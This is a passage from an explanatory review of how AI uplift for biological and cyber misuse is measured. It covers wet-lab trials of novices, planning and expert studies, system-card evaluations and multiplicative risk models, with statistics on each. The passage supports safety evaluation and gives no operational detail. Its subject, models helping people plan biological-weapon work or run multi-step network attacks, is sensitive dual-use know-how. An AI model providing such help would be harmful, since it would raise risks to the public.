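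Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the widest gap at 69% against 55%, and worse on the fifth, at 16% against 18%. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The widest gap became significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection.

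Some further analyses suggest that the models may have helped. Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a single regression. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The regression gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is better treated as suggestive than as a test.

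They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps of a task come in sequence and a lead at the first step tends to carry over to the next. On one task, people with models finished about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never finished as taking all the time available, so part of the gain is that more people with models finished at all.

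### A result that rests on nine people

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79. The confidence interval is wide enough that the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been without them or multiplying it by two and a half.

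A study's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if there really is one. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, which would have given them 90% power. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning a doubling of the odds of finishing (successes divided by failures). A trial like this one would therefore miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

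For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result beforehand. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. At 27%, about 21 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a quarter of novices with mid-2025 models could do this work in eight weeks.

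The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecast *ratio*, because 27% divided by 12% is 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. People who say that the trial "found no uplift" are claiming more than the main result supports. So are people who say that it "ruled out a large uplift", unless they mean a large number of extra successes per hundred people.

In a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial argues that it was informative partly because it showed how well novices do without AI. Experts had disagreed considerably about this. The virologists' median forecast for the internet group was 30%, more than four times the actual rate. Future trials can now plan around a realistic figure, and anyone who hears that a model doubles success will know roughly what the rate is without it.

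Researchers can also lose statistical power by choosing a task that is too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, because a task that most people can complete without AI leaves little room for uplift. But a task can also be too hard, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where almost nobody finished the core sequence with or without a model. A task of medium difficulty gives the most statistical information, but it may be a poor stand-in for the harder task that evaluators worry about.

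The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each could attempt a three-day laboratory task twice, and the size of the effect depends on what one counts:

| Outcome | With the model | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
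| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the result | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

All three outcomes are reasonable, but with groups of five, none of the ratios means much. Staff also briefly helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap because an expert's hint can replace what a model would have supplied. The pilot's researchers acknowledged this and didn't treat the numbers as a test of anything.

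### Was it the hands or the advice?

An obvious explanation for the laboratory trial's weak result is that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing. A model can pass on written knowledge, but it can't do the laboratory work for them. If that was why the novices failed, better models might not help them much.

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND challenged this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the 77 people who had models, looking at one task that began with a purely computational step and continued with laboratory work. In the original coding, 56 people had passed the computational step but only 12 of them had completed the task, so laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

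Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the computational step according to what each person had actually used in their last attempt. By that standard only 29 people could have succeeded in the laboratory. Their counts imply the following breakdown:

| Of the 77 people with models | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted nothing for the computational step | 17 | 17 |
| Failed at the computational step | 4 | 31 |
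| Passed it but failed in the laboratory work | 44 | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

The number of successes is the same, but most of the failures among people who tried are now counted as failures at the computer rather than in the laboratory. The success rate for the laboratory work therefore rises from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so for this task, much of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill was at least partly due to wrong answers.

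This doesn't rule out a lack of hands-on skill as a cause of failure. Completing the task required both a right answer and adequate laboratory work, so they were component causes of the same success, and someone could lack both. The recoding classifies each person by their first error, so some of the 31 might have failed in the laboratory even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the success rate for the laboratory work could be *as high as* 41%. The shares of failures due to bad advice and to poor technique can overlap and add up to more than 100%, as shares of successes can.

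These counts cover only the group that had models, so they also don't show that people would have done better without the models. The internet group's success rate on the same task was about the same, at 18%. By the original coding, the two groups had also passed the computational step at similar rates. It seems more accurate to say that the models didn't improve on a web search here than that they held people back.

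Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who submitted something had passed the computational step, and 41% of them had then completed the laboratory work, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded instead of 12, or 32% instead of 16%. This is a generous estimate for a single task, because it assumes that the people who failed the computational step would have done as well in the laboratory as those who passed. But it shows how a trial's result can become outdated as models improve, even if people's laboratory skills don't.

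### The same generation of models on written tasks

Written tests gave a very different result. Zhang's study appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial and used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest. According to the study's abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

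The 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, since its interval is labeled as an odds-ratio interval in the study. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, so people with models were about 3.4 times as accurate. That is still a big effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1.

This evidence comes from only 57 people. Ten, none with a science or engineering background, did the written and multiple-choice problems, with models on some tasks and without them on others. The other 47, who could program, did the coding problems, usually one each. Comparing each of the ten with themselves helps cancel out differences in ability, but even hundreds of their answers are better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general.

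People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, they scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. For that set, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and Zhang suggests that this meant participants had to read a source rather than search for one. If so, the researchers had supplied a component that a model would otherwise have helped people find. A model's measured effect can disappear when everyone already has what it offers, even though the model is no less capable.

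On most sets, the best model working alone also beat the novices who used models. On one set, the model alone scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one. On another set, the novices with models beat every model working alone.

An uplift trial therefore measures a model and its users together. The METR post makes the same point about the laboratory trial, where 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. With practice, participants might have got more out of the same models, in which case the trial understates what the models could contribute. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better on the one task where they could check. The METR post leaves open whether such trials underestimate or overestimate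 effects in the real world.

The effect was much larger on written tests partly because they require only text, which a language model can produce. In a laboratory, people also have to carry out a correct answer by hand, over several days, with equipment they have never used. The comparison group in the laboratory trial also had a strong tool of its own, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the SecureBio and RAND recoding suggests that the difficulty of physical work doesn't fully explain the difference. Many people with models in the laboratory trial went wrong at a step they could do on a screen, where a test like Zhang's might have led one to expect the most help.

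### Making a plan and improving one

Planning trials fall between the two because participants write a long plan but nobody carries it out. In a July 2026 study for Amazon by Gupta and colleagues, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attackers in four domains, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

The study separates two kinds of help. "Generative" uplift is help in making a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing people who had the model from the start with people who had a search engine. "Revisionist" uplift is help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by how much people's first-day plans improved when they revised them with the model. In the language of component causes, the causal complement for revisionist uplift already includes a plan. A model could help someone who has no idea where to begin but be of little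 use to someone with a decent draft, or the reverse.

In at least one domain, the two analyses found statistically significant changes in opposite directions. In another, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their technical content. Averaging both kinds of help would have hidden these differences.

An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and was at least a tenth of the length of the rating scale. It had to meet both conditions for making plans and for improving them. Only one of the four domains passed. The researchers fixed this strict rule in advance, and it protects against false alarms when there are dozens of measures to compare. However, under this rule, a model that greatly helped people to start a plan but did nothing for people with a draft would not count as giving material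 uplift. The study did not confirm uplift by its own definition in the other three domains, but this doesn't show that there was none.

After the model exceeded the threshold in one domain, Amazon retrained it, strengthened its filters for that domain, and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the threshold. This was a good use of a planning trial because Amazon could act on the result without knowing how many attacks the model might lead to.

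In their comparison of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 planning trial by Anthropic with an uplift of 2.53 times. According to Zhang, uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang also criticises earlier uplift studies for their very small samples, some of eight to ten people. A figure like 2.53 comes from grades rather than counts of people, so a score two and a half times as high doesn't mean a plan is two and a half times as likely to work. A higher-scoring plan may still not work at all if it has one fatal flaw.

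### Trials with newer models

By early December 2026, no full laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest is a small planning study in the *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, from the open-weight developer Reflection. It assigned ten participants to each of two models and found no statistically significant difference between them, but with groups that small, only a very large difference would have been likely to reach significance. Every participant had a model, so the study can test whether one model helps more than the other, but not how much either adds to what novices can do with the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

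Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Setting up the 2025 trial took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. It proposes running such trials about every six months, each with several models, to check whether the quicker tests that companies use at every release can be trusted between trials. The post adds that this makes sense only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the weights.

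Forecasters don't expect the next trial to turn out very differently. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that a median of 7% of the model group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis came out, and 7% may prove too low if 2026 models really have stopped making the mistakes it describes. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

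### Thirty per cent of what?

The formula (RR − 1)/RR converts these results into excess fractions, which are uncertain guides to shares of harm. The pooled ratio of 1.42 from the laboratory trial gives 30%. The 4.16 from the written tasks gives 76%, but the formula requires the ratio of accuracies, which gives about 71%. The main laboratory result of 0.79 gives −27%, with a range from −317% to +62%. It rests on nine successes, too few to show whether the fraction is positive or negative.

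The first difficulty with these figures is that they measure proxies for harm, not shares of any real harm. The 30% is a share of successes at a typical laboratory task among people with models. If the estimate is right, about three in ten of those successes would not have occurred within the time allowed without the models. The 71% is a share of correct answers. Converting that into a share of harms would require assuming that harms rise in exact proportion to correct answers, and nobody has evidence for that.

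The other difficulty is that the researchers provided parts of the model's causal complement. In the laboratory trial, they provided an equipped laboratory, the materials, safety training, pay and 156 hours of working time. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. In the planning study, the researchers supplied the attacker's motive in a page-long biography. If someone lacks a necessary part of the complement and can't get it, the model has no effect on the final harm, however large the ratio in the trial.

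A trial could also understate a model's share of the harm, because a model that adds little in the laboratory might add more at a stage that the trial left out. There is no general rule for correcting a proxy upwards or downwards.

Parry and colleagues come closest to quantifying the gap. They asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of people without. By the usual formula, the models would account for 80% of the successes in the model group. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.7% in that case, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of the model group finished. A five-fold rise in laboratory success therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. If half of the model group finished, a ten-fold rise, the estimate was 1.3%, a little over four times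 the 0.3% figure.

These are guesses about an event that may never happen, and the forecasters disagreed widely about it. But it makes sense that the risk would rise by less than success in the laboratory, because the outbreaks they were asked about include accidents as well as attacks, and either could begin without a novice or a language model.

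## Does the effect depend on who uses the model and what else they have?

The same model could have produced quite different trial results with other participants or in another setting. Rothman and Greenland's general principle is that the strength of a cause's effect depends on how common its causal complements are in the population at the time, so the measured effect can change a lot while the mechanism stays the same.

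One of their examples is yellow shanks, a trait that a fowl develops only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain, and concludes that it is genetic. The same mechanism leads another farmer to conclude that the trait comes from diet, because this farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds yellow corn and the rest white.

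Suppose a third farmer has a flock in which one bird in ten carries the genes. Switching this flock from white corn to yellow would raise the share of birds with yellow shanks from 0 to 10%, while the same switch in a flock of only the susceptible strain would raise it from 0 to 100%. The first farmer can't measure the effect of yellow corn, because every bird in that flock already eats it.

An uplift study measures what a model adds to the skills and equipment its participants have. If researchers give everyone a laboratory, they measure the model's effect for people who have one. If the model is useful only to people with laboratory skill, and researchers recruit only people without it, they will find no effect. That result would be correct for the participants but wrong if applied to a trained biologist.

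### Trials with experts

In a 2024 trial, OpenAI gave written tasks about biological threats to 50 experts who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. Some of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised the completeness of answers by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

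The experts' larger gains are what one would expect if expertise makes the model more useful. But the difference between the two gains is even less certain than the gains themselves. OpenAI also gave the experts, but not the students, a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which may be why the students gained less.

More recent evidence comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish about their tests of a new model. For its card on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a long technical plan in 16 hours. Twelve used the model with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. The mean score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, as a fraction of the maximum. (*Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group. Anthropic's chart also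 includes the control group from an earlier trial, which may explain the discrepancy.)

The grading scheme also listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the best had two. The model improved the plans, but no participant in any group produced a complete one.

Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical errors over five runs, about the same as when biologists used it. A biology doctorate therefore doesn't seem to have added much to what the model could do on this task. Specialists in biological defence did better in a separate exercise, using the model to develop largely feasible scenarios. So the expertise that helps may be more specialised than a doctorate in biology. However, the specialists rated their own scenarios, while other experts graded the biologists' work.

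Anthropic has since repeated a team exercise with two newer models. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, and planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. In June 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. In September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. But according to Anthropic, the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

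These exercises are very small. If all six teams in June had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so we can't tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants who answered a question about this in September thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion. Every team also included someone skilled at using the model, and a person working alone might not have that skill.

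In the September exercise, specialists noticed a trade-off missing from the model's answers. Across Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. The specialists' advantage probably isn't recall, since Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice test where experts averaged 0.22.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the rarest experts, but objects that the human evidence may come from fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemistry. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. Three people are too few to show whether the model helps some chemists much more than others or whether the third had a bad session. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same card, describes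 Anthropic's tests for the most serious capabilities as "largely vibe checks", partly because the models keep passing the formal tests. The results are also one version behind, because Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Looking for differences within a trial

Hong and colleagues compared different kinds of novice within Active Site's laboratory trial to see whether the models' effect depended on the user. They used only one task, because too few people had succeeded at the others. They found no evidence that the effect depended on nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90), previous experience of biology (P = 0.27) or previous experience of language models (P = 0.12).

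The estimated odds ratio for success with better nonverbal reasoning was 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the group with models. These are nearly the same, and the direct test of the difference between them had a P value of 0.90. Only the internet group's ratio was statistically significant, but that isn't a good reason to conclude that the models made reasoning ability less important.

The trial had little power to detect such differences. Even the models' effect on this task across all participants wasn't statistically significant. The participants also had too little variation in experience. Nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience could join, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience in biology. Hong and colleagues could compare complete beginners with slightly more experienced participants, but not with biologists. They suggest that experts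 may get more from models than novices do, because experts can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

### A smaller ratio and a larger difference

Reviewers of Mythos Preview reported that the model "helps most where the user knows least", although one cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic reported that in the chemistry tests, Mythos 5 provided more capability to users with more expertise. The two findings are compatible if the first is about relative gains and the second about absolute ones.

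Let p be the proportion of people who have all the model's complements for a task, and q the proportion who would succeed without the model. Suppose that the two are independent and that the model never makes anyone fail. Then

risk difference = p × (1 − q)

risk ratio = 1 + p × (1 − q) / q

Expertise and resources tend to raise both p and q. A higher p means that the model can help more people. A higher q means that more of them would have succeeded anyway, which always lowers the ratio. With invented figures:

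| | Have the complements (p) | Succeed without the model (q) | Succeed with it | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5.0 |
| Experts | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.75 |
| A well-resourced organisation | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 4.5 points | 1.05 |

The model multiplies the novices' success rate by five, so the usual formula attributes 80% of their successes to it, compared with 43% of the experts' successes. But the model adds more than seven times as many successes per hundred experts as per hundred novices.

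Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect a similar pattern for states and groups with equivalent resources. Such groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they also have specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. But as the last row of the table shows, a group that already succeeds 95% of the time can't gain more than five percentage points. If a model makes such a group more dangerous, it will mostly do so by speeding up the group's work or letting it attempt something harder, and counting successes at a fixed task wouldn't measure either.

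Published results show the same pattern. The ratio was higher for the novices in Zhang's written tests (3.4) than for the biologists with Mythos Preview (1.7), but the gain was smaller (12 points against 27). However, the tasks, models and scoring differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

### Whom should evaluators test?

The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempted some harm, the model would produce about 40 extra successes among the novices and three among the experts, based on the figures in the table. Experts would account for more of the extra successes only if their number exceeded 13% of the number of novices.

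This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 4% of novices have everything else they need. People who favour testing experts and organised groups think the real figure is close to zero, which would make the number of novices almost irrelevant. They also think experts already have many of the other components. Chan and colleagues point out that groups can also pool what their members have. Aum Shinrikyo, the group that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science.

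As models improve, they should become dangerous first when used by people who lack only one component, and only later by people who lack several. Evaluators who wait for novices to succeed may get their warning long after models have begun to help experts.

Recent events suggest that skilled users deserve attention. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Leong adds that state-backed research groups were involved (*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026). The phrase "could support" doesn't establish that these people intended to build a weapon, and the fact that they were blocked doesn't show how much the model had helped them.

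Novices are much easier to study than experts. Active Site could recruit 153 novices by setting a simple limit on laboratory experience, but a recent graduate and a senior professor can both count as experts despite having very different skills. One solution is to compare each expert with themselves, as Zhang did with some novices.

The choice of participants should depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. A trial with experts gives better early warning of a danger, while a trial with novices shows whether the danger has spread to a much larger population. Neither group represents people with some university training in biology. Chan and colleagues think these people may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

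### Applying a result to other people

Separate results for novices and experts let readers estimate the effect in a population with a different mix of users. With the figures in the table, the average gain would be 17 percentage points in a trial with equal numbers of novices and experts, but about 4.3 points in a population with 99 novices for every expert. Someone who knew only the trial's average would overestimate the gain in that population by a factor of four.

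Reweighting by expertise isn't enough if the trial also supplied other resources that make the model more useful. Suppose the experts gained 30 points in a trial that provided a laboratory, but only one in ten similar people outside the trial could get one. If the model does nothing for the rest, the average gain outside the trial would be three points.

Removing a resource from both groups can affect a study's result as much as supplying one. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and allowed participants to read online forums but not to post. This prevented outside help that would have made the groups harder to compare. But real users can ask other people for advice, and it's hard to say how that would change the model's effect. A knowledgeable friend might make the model unnecessary, or more useful by catching its mistakes.

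A model's safeguards can also depend on who is using it. Anthropic describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A trial without safeguards therefore estimates what the model could do for someone with full access, which most users don't have.

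### When the user has other tools

The things that complement a model can include software and machines as well as skills. Chan and colleagues describe a system that combined language models with specialised tools and helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In another study, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that correctly directed a laboratory robot in three validation experiments. These were legitimate research projects, but they suggest that automation could provide some of the skill that novices lack. A model that adds little for a novice at an ordinary laboratory bench might add more for a novice who has a robot.

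Several AI systems that are each too limited to complete a task may be able to complete it together. But a general-purpose model adds less if a specialised program already does the same analysis well. An evaluator who tests a model by itself won't find out whether other tools increase or reduce what it adds.

Trials differ in which models and tools they give participants. Hong and colleagues let participants use models from three companies, so their result includes any benefit from combining models but can't be attributed to a particular one. Anthropic gave the biologists in its trial Claude with search and research tools. That result is easier to attribute to Claude, but it leaves out any benefit from also using another company's model. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not represent the worst case, or the effect of models combined with better interfaces and automated laboratory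 equipment.

The available tools also change after a model's release. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of the 57 leading tools it examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Most such tools have legitimate uses, and the survey doesn't show how many would make a general-purpose model more dangerous.

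Suppose a new tool raises the share of novices who have the model's complements from 4% to 20%, and novices can't benefit from the tool without the model. The model's effect on novices would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 20, although the model hadn't changed. An evaluation done only at release would miss this increase. Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on all its current models, which lets it reassess older ones. But the complements may come from other companies or university laboratories, whose tools those reports don't cover.

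## How does help with one step change the chance of a catastrophe?

A trial can show that a model makes people better at one part of a project. To say how much more harm would follow, someone has to connect that part to all the others, and to the number of people who try. Risk modellers do this by calculating expected harm. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues use

expected harm = N × P × h

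where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. They calculate this with AI and without it, and the difference is the harm they attribute to AI.

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year, 0.81% of attempts succeed, and each success does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 8.1 units a year. If a model doubles the success rate and encourages people to make 15 attempts, expected harm rises to 24.3, so the model adds 16.2 units. The higher success rate alone would have added 8.1, and the extra attempts alone 4.05. The other 4.05 arises because the extra attempts also have the higher success rate. An uplift trial measures something like the change in the success rate, but it can't measure how many more people would try.

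### When every step must succeed

The probability of success is usually the most complex of the three terms, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break it into steps. If an attack needs every step, they multiply the steps' probabilities. Four steps with a 30% chance each give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81%. Suppose a model can double the chance of success at some of them:

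| Steps the model helps with | Chance of completing all four | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81% | – |
| Step 1 | 1.62% | 0.81 |
| Step 2 | 1.62% | 0.81 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 3.24% | 2.43 |
| All four | 12.96% | 12.15 |

Helping with steps 1 and 2 together adds 2.43 points, while the separate gains add up to 1.62. As with the two-stage disease described earlier, this additive interaction arises only because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied.

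Help with one step raises the chance of a catastrophe by the improvement at that step times the chance that all the other steps succeed. Here that is 0.3 × 0.027, or 0.81 percentage points. If any other step has no chance of success, the help adds nothing.

A very hard step also caps the chance of completing the project. If three steps each have a 30% chance of success and a fourth has a 1% chance, the chance of completing all four is 0.027%. Perfect help with the three easier steps would raise it to 1%. That is still a 37-fold increase, so an evaluator who says that the hard step "limits" the risk should also say how far below that limit the risk was without help.

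The number of steps affects who is likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models this for biological risks. It assumes that powerful actors are rare, weak ones are common, and more power means a better chance at each independent step. When there are many steps, a powerful actor is the likely culprit. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become more likely culprits than powerful ones.

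Invented figures show how fast this can happen. Suppose that a project has four steps, and that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step, while 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. We would expect one success among the weak actors and 6.6 among the strong. If a model reliably completed two of the steps for anyone, we would expect 100 successes among the weak actors and 8.1 among the strong.

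### When any route will do

Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If two independent routes to a step each have a 30% chance and people can try both, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51

Replacing one of the four steps with this pair of routes raises the chance of completing the project from 0.81% to 1.38%. A modeller who listed only one of the routes would therefore underestimate the risk. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues criticise treating every stage of a biological attack as a single obstacle.

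A model also adds less when people have alternatives. If they already have a route with a 30% chance of success, a model that provides another equally good one raises the chance at that step by 21 points, not 30, because some people would have succeeded by either route. If the step was previously impossible, the same model would add the full 30 points and could make the whole project possible.

Murray and colleagues use a separate rule for cases where an attacker who chooses one route can't try the others, for example because a failed attempt would expose them. If an attacker has to choose between two routes that each have a 30% chance of success, their overall chance is 30%, rather than the 51% they would have if they could try both.

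### Why the simple product can be wrong

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is exact if each one is the chance of success *among people who have completed the earlier steps*. Separate tests of each step usually measure how often people in general succeed, and people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next.

Suppose that half of those who attempt the four-step project have a 50% chance at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at every step is still 30%, but 3.13% of attempts succeed, nearly four times the 0.81% you get by multiplying the averages. Almost all the successes come from the skilled half.

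The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the same pattern. In the internet group, the success rates on the three core tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, or about one person in the group of 76, but five people completed all three. In the group with models, the rates were 69%, 16% and 18%, which multiply to 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. Active Site describes the chance of finishing as the product of the chances at each task, which is correct only if the chance at each later task is measured among people who succeeded at the earlier ones.

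Someone who knew only the separate rates would also have predicted that models raise the completion rate by about two thirds. The trial did not find this effect but was too small to rule it out.

Murray and colleagues suggest handling correlations between steps by adding the attacker's skill to the risk model as a shared cause of several steps. Anterola and colleagues ignore these correlations in their cyber calculation. For biological attacks, they propose estimating each step separately for each level of attacker, which would account for differences between levels but not within them.

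Retries also change the answer. If people can try each step three times, and each try has an independent 30% chance of success, they complete a step 65.7% of the time and the whole project 18.6% of the time. A model that doubles the chance per try at one step raises the total to 26.5%. Compared with allowing only one try per step, the relative increase falls from 100% to 42%, but the absolute gain rises from 0.81 to nearly 8 percentage points. More tries will help much less if people fail because they keep relying on the same wrong answer.

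A model may also change who attempts the project. Suppose ten people a year try, each with a 2% chance of success. A model raises their chance to 3% and attracts 40 less capable people, who each have a 1% chance with its help. Expected successes rise from 0.2 a year to 0.7, but the average success rate falls from 2% to 1.4%. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, but acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try.

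### A calculation for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues developed their method for cyberattacks, which have past incidents to draw on. They combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios and discard most of them. They break each remaining scenario into parts and estimate each part assuming attackers don't use AI. Then they ask experts what each estimate would be if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. To get a range for the total, they run many simulations, drawing values from the range each expert considers plausible.

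This takes up to a month of part-time expert work for one scenario. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates for others. To test whether a human reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about the reviewer, but it shows only that the expert could recognise figures that didn't fit current opinion.

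Anterola and colleagues apply the approach to a model with the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They calculate that it would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if the public could use it. Their baseline without AI is $500 billion, so the implied excess fraction is 68/568, or 12%. The fraction would still be 12% if the true baseline were $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the added harm would change in proportion. The fraction comes from the illustrative values they chose for how much AI increases attacks and their success.

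About 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. The calculation leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, who may be best prepared against these attacks. If better defences prevented three quarters of the added harm from these attacks, the total added harm would fall to about $31 billion.

For more skilled attackers, Anterola and colleagues use a test in which models attempted a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network, so they don't have to multiply the probabilities of success at each step. Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, while no model from before 2026 had finished it. Because the test covers the whole chain, its results include any correlation between steps. However, they don't measure success against real companies, and the number of attacks has to be estimated separately.

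### Why there is no equivalent number for biology

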